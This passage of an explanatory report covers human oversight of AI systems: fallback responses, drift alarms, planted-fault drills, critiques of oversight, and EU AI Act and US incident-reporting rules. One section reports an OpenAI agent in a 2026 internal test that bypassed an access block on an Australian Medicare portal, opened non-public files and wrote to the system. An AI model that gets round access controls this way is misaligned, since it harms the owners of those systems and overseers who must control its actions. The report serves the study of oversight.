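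| Restrict the system's use | Which cases the fault affects | A manager or committee | Hours to days | The limits leave out some affected cases |
| Fall back on manual work or simple rules | That the alternative works in the new conditions | The head of the service | Hours, if staff are ready | Backlogs, and errors by staff who are out of practice |
| Roll back to an earlier version | That the earlier version lacks the fault | The operator or vendor | Hours to days | Old faults return |
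| Retrain the model | The likely cause, and correct answers for new cases | Developers, with the service's approval | Weeks to months | New faults, or the same fault learned again |
| Withdraw the system | That its harm outweighs its benefit and no narrower remedy is enough | Senior management | Hours to months | People lose whatever help it gave |

In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects a single report, a governance committee limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. Information therefore has to pass between people with different powers, and it can get lost. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

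Overseers often have to act before they are sure that a fault is real. Suppose a fault, if it exists, harms 20 patients a day, while the system gives 4 patients a day an equally large benefit. Switching the system off is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 20%, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. If overseers know that the fault could affect only one group of patients, and the system benefits one patient a day in that group, switching it off for that group is worthwhile if the probability is above 5%. An explanation that correctly identifies the group therefore lets overseers act on weaker evidence. If it identifies the wrong group, the harm continues while overseers believe they have dealt with it.

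Having people take over from an AI system can be impossible when the system makes many decisions. If each of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions takes ten minutes by hand, the agency needs 208 full-time staff to replace the system. If the fault can only affect a group with 500 decisions a day, the agency needs about ten. It would have to keep those ten people trained while the system was working well, when their salaries might look like a waste of money.

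A rollback works only if an earlier version suits the new conditions. Retraining takes longer because developers need enough new cases with known answers and must test the new model before staff rely on it. In the meantime, somebody must choose one of the quicker responses.

Overriding an AI agent may come too late, because a deleted file or a sent payment can't always be undone. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend that software outside the model decide which actions the agent may take. The agent could carry out low-risk actions by itself, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and wait for independent verification of high-risk ones. This gives overseers time for the actions that matter most, but somebody has to sort actions by risk beforehand, and an unforeseen situation can make a routine action dangerous.

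### From a complaint to an alarm

After containing a problem, overseers can make it easier to catch next time, beginning with a specific description of the hazard. A complaint such as "too many alerts" is too vague. For Michigan's sepsis alerts, the staff could begin by noting that the model may mistake a viral fever for a sign of bacterial sepsis, and that nurses who get many false alerts may ignore a correct one. An explanation of the model might reveal its reliance on fever, but only the nurses could report how they respond to the alerts.

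Next, the hospital needs to set a requirement specific enough to show when the model has failed. It might require that at least one in ten alerts for patients with a confirmed viral infection be for someone who develops sepsis. A model could meet this requirement by giving almost no alerts, so the hospital would also have to specify what share of sepsis cases the model must catch. Doctors have to choose these figures because the choice involves weighing missed cases against false alarms.

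Engineers then turn the requirement into a test. Before every update, they run the model on records of patients with viral infections, some of whom also had sepsis, and block the release if the model fails. OpenAI had no such test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

A test on stored records can't detect the next change in the hospital, so the staff also need an alarm. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and 10% of them, or 40, normally set off an alert on a given day. If the patients are independent, the standard deviation is 6 (√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6), so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 58 patients, or 14.5%. At a hospital that followed the average in Wong and colleagues' study, the alarm would have gone off in the second week after the first COVID-19 case. In practice, many patients stay for several days, so the hospital should base the threshold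 on how much its own figures vary.

The alarm also needs a person responsible for it and an agreed first response, such as checking 20 recent alerts within a day. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording which signals overseers receive, how often they check them, what leads them to intervene and why they made each decision. After an incident, the hospital could compare this record with what people actually did.

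Every new alarm adds to overseers' work. A hospital with 30 alarms, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, would have a false alarm about every three days. Overseers should therefore review old alarms and remove those that are no longer useful. An alarm for unusually few alerts is worth keeping, because a drop in alerts is unlikely to prompt complaints.

### Testing oversight with planted faults

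An organisation can measure its overseers' performance directly by planting faults and recording what happens. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. For an AI system, testers would alter some outputs, keep the errors from reaching the public, and count how many the overseers detected, how many they escalated to the right person, and how many were stopped before a deadline.

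Suppose testers plant 40 faults. Overseers notice 28 of them and report 21, and the organisation stops 14 in time. The overall success rate is 35%, but the separate counts show where to improve. Overseers missed 12 faults and left 7 others unreported, and the organisation responded too late to another 7. Better explanations might help with the 12 missed faults, while the other failures call for a clearer reporting line or more authority. With only 40 faults, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

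Planted faults can train overseers as well as test them. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter system errors in training can become better at recognising errors later. However, Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had received AI training.

The tests will probably make oversight look better than it is. In the capacity example, the reviewer sees a real case of the new fault about once every four days. If testers plant ten faults a day, the reviewer will expect to find some and will look harder than usual. Testers can keep the type of fault secret to test how overseers handle a surprise, but can plant only faults that they have thought of. Overseers may also dismiss a real fault as a drill.

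A drill should include stopping the system, since a stop button that nobody has tried may not work. A drill could also provide evidence that the experiments with clinicians lack, if a random half of the overseers received explanations while a system that had been working began to fail. Reliably detecting an improvement in the success rate from 35% to 50% would require about 170 planted faults in each half. That is a lot for one hospital, but several could manage it together.

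Gaube and colleagues consider how to evaluate oversight an open problem, partly because legal requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria. Planted faults would not solve this, because a regulator would still have to decide whether stopping 35% of them was enough. That decision should depend on how much harm the other 65% could do.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the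 United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

If people can't catch an algorithm's errors, promising that they will gives false comfort. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court worried about due process and the accuracy of a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does raises all the worries the court hoped discretion would settle. An agency that trusts an algorithm only with frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

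Oversight can also shift blame downwards. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green calls this institutional oversight.

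Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some settings. In an example from Green's own article, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Green also accepts that research may improve oversight, and suggests asking people for their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. That idea needs testing in each setting, because in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who had to do this ended up less accurate once the AI was failing.

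Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular output. The evidence against that kind of checking has little bearing on a committee that follows weekly figures and can switch a system off, as Michigan's did. The advice to repair or abandon a flawed algorithm also assumes that somebody knows about the flaw, but some flaws appear only when conditions change, so an approval based on last year's evidence may not hold this year.

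Still, unforeseen faults make it easier for an agency to offer the false comfort that Green describes, because it can always promise that a person will catch whatever its tests missed. Green's demand for evidence is a good answer to that promise. The agency with 10,000 daily decisions would have to disclose that its reviewer checks 2.4% of them, that a new fault would affect at least 42 people on average before the reviewer saw it, and how long stopping the fault would then take. The public could decide whether that was acceptable, and reconsider if the agency's cases or staffing changed.

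## What the law requires of explanations and overseers

Green would require agencies to show that oversight works before they use an algorithm. No law described here requires this, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, has detailed rules on oversight. Argentina, South Africa and other countries also require human involvement in decisions made with AI, though *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes their rules as less specific.

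The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Some duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and others on deployers, the organisations that use it. The main duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

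| Overseers must be able to | What explanations can contribute | What else overseers need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | A picture of which inputs the model relies on | Test results, outcomes, alarms, news of changes in the environment |
| (b) Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on outputs | Little, and they can make over-reliance worse | Training, and feedback on their own mistakes |
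| (c) Interpret outputs correctly | Reasons for a particular output | The meaning of the score and how often it is right |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override an output | Grounds for doubting an output | Authority and time |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Almost nothing | A working stop control, permission to use it and a fallback |

Only item (c) mentions anything like explanations, giving "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what overseers should take into account, if available. A provider might therefore comply without offering any post hoc explanation. This isn't necessarily a gap, because a nurse interpreting a sepsis score needs to know how often patients with that score develop sepsis, and a feature attribution would not tell her that.

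Item (a) matters most when conditions change, because "unexpected performance" can include faults that nobody has listed. Article 14 covers risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A hospital that runs a sepsis model during a pandemic is still using it for its intended purpose, so the article would cover a European case like Michigan's even if nobody had foreseen the virus.

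*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that item (b) is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 15 seconds per scan encourages over-reliance even if the provider's manual warns against it.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

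### Information and authority for deployers

Article 13 requires providers to include in the instructions for use the system's expected accuracy, its oversight measures and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks. Providers must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The instructions would not cover a new disease, but they would still help an overseer notice its effects, because they state how accurate the system should be.

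Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Deployers must also monitor the system based on the provider's instructions, which may predate the change that causes a problem.

The duty to suspend a system is better suited to unforeseen faults. If deployers have reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They do not have to find the cause first. A European hospital that paused its alerts as Michigan did would therefore be acting in line with the article if the alerts gave it reason to suspect such a risk.

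Deployers must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. These logs help investigators reconstruct a fault, but deployers may have deleted them if no one discovers the fault within that time.

### Explanations for the people affected

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Rotterdam did not tell its welfare recipients this. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

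This right belongs to the affected person, not the overseer. The article does not mention the model's internal reasons, so a deployer might argue that explaining how staff used the score is enough. According to a piece published by AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

Such explanations could still help overseers indirectly. If 40 rejected applicants learn that the same job change counted against them, and several can show that the reasoning is wrong, the deployer has evidence of a pattern. Like complaints, though, requests for explanations would reveal little about cases a system wrongly fails to flag.

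### What applies in December 2026

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main ones because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | In application, in a weaker form since July |
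| Information, oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 13, 14 and 26) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| Monitoring, incident reports and explanations of decisions (Articles 72, 73 and 86) | Not expressly postponed, but of doubtful effect until the high-risk rules apply |

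The third row is uncertain because the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but these three articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists monitoring and incident reporting for AI in regulated products as applicable since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* instead gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the high-risk rules and does not list these articles separately.

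The formal reading may make little difference in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't apply yet. The monitoring duty is also meant to show whether systems meet the requirements of Section 2, which EU lawmakers have postponed too.

The literacy rule does apply, but it requires less than it used to. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended text does not require them to guarantee any particular level. An organisation could comply by running a training course that leaves overseers unable to recognise a fault.

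The Omnibus also confirms a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates. Providers can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. A system can therefore keep the exemption even if the patients or applicants it is used on have changed completely. The Act has a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

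### When the system changes, and when only the world does

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and welfare, Article 43 lets providers do this without an outside body. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Recital 128 lists examples of changes that could require one, including a new software architecture or a new intended purpose.

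If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment are exempt. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that this lets providers choose how broadly to describe future changes. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, both of which supported or contributed to the series.

CERRE's examples show how hard it can be to tell whether a change is substantial. If a company takes a tool approved for ranking outside applicants and uses it to choose staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the company only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff through the vendor's own settings. Those adjustments may change the risk without changing the code or training data.

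In another example, a hospital uses four AI systems. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of A then releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but it may make C worse.

Suppose, for example, that the old version of A rated 300 of 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new version rates only 200 of them as high-risk. At least 100 patients now get looser alarm thresholds on the ward, although neither they nor system C has changed. An explanation of C could show that the risk class loosened the threshold, but not that the meaning of the class had changed, so staff would also need to be told about the update to A.

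These rules fit AI agents poorly. When a company uses a general-purpose model for hiring, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the model's purpose. But CERRE notes that an agent with access to a company's files might start contributing to hiring decisions without anyone having chosen that purpose.

The United States has a comparable rule for medical devices. In August 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one (Mondaq,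 *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application.

A sepsis model's plan might let its manufacturer retrain it on recent records and release the new version if it passes a set of tests. In a pandemic, that could shorten the wait for a repair. But the plan might not cover a repair that required a new input, such as a virus test result.

The EU and US approaches both regulate changes to the product. Concept drift can make a model dangerous without changing the product, so somebody has to notice the drift before it can lead to a new EU assessment or a planned US update.

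Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The Act does not specify which changes the monitoring must be able to detect, or how quickly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and the Omnibus describes the template as voluntary.

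### Deadlines that start when somebody notices

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health, to national authorities. They must report as soon as they establish a likely link to the AI system, and no later than 15 days after they or the deployer learn of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the facts are still unclear, they can send an incomplete report first.

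Providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This protects the evidence needed to explain a fault. If a provider retrained the model and kept no copy, nobody could rerun the version that failed.

One aim of these reports is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft dates from September.

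California and New York have laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, and from 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The RAISE Act covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

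The breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows why prompt notice matters. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up public medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal. According to Mynavi News, the agent bypassed a block on its access, opened public and non-public files, and wrote to files on the system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was taking part in an internal test and that the portal held no individual private or financial data.

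OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing earlier tests for misaligned behaviour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September but did not mention the intrusion. The company notified the government on 10 September through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, so the news took even longer to reach ministers. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August validating and investigating the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays in Canberra as well.

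The notice came 84 days after the intrusion. If the American deadlines had applied, counting from the day OpenAI discovered the breach, it would have come sooner:

| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72 hours | 14 August | 57 |
| California's 15 days | 26 August | 69 |
| What happened | 10 September | 84 |

Even the strictest deadline would have removed only 27 of the 84 days, because 54 had passed before OpenAI noticed anything. Those 27 days could still have mattered, because the Australian government had no reason to search its logs for the agent, close the gap or check other websites until it received notice. The prime minister later said that three more government systems might have been affected, and a task force is examining why nobody in Australia discovered the intrusion.

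These laws also probably would not cover such an incident if it happened in their own territory. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer and so increases the risk of catastrophe, but nobody has reported such deception in this incident. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and an agent in an internal test of general knowledge would probably not be one. Mandatory reports can warn other overseers of a new danger only if the law counts early, less harmful cases as incidents.

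### What would count as proof

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to prove that its overseers can detect a new fault. Article 14 comes closest, since people who can "effectively" oversee a system should be able to notice its faults. But the Act provides no measure of effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes it as an open challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

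Article 72 requires providers to collect data that show whether a system continues to meet the requirements of Section 2, which include human oversight under Article 14. A regulator could reasonably read this as a duty to collect evidence that oversight works in use, for example from tests with planted faults. The text does not say so explicitly, and providers could object that they don't control the deployer's staff.

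IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart. This is weak evidence, because a chart may show who has authority to stop a system but not whether that person would notice a reason to stop it.

Technical standards may settle how much evidence is enough. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Delays to the standards were one reason for the Omnibus. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that work on them continues despite the postponement.

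The wording of the oversight standard could matter more than the general duty in Article 14. If the standard requires only a named overseer, a training record and a stop button, a provider could meet it without testing whether anyone notices a fault. The standard could instead require providers to report how many unannounced faults overseers caught in a trial and how long they took to stop the system. Providers would then have to run the trial with people who resemble the deployer's staff, and repeat it when the system or its use changed.
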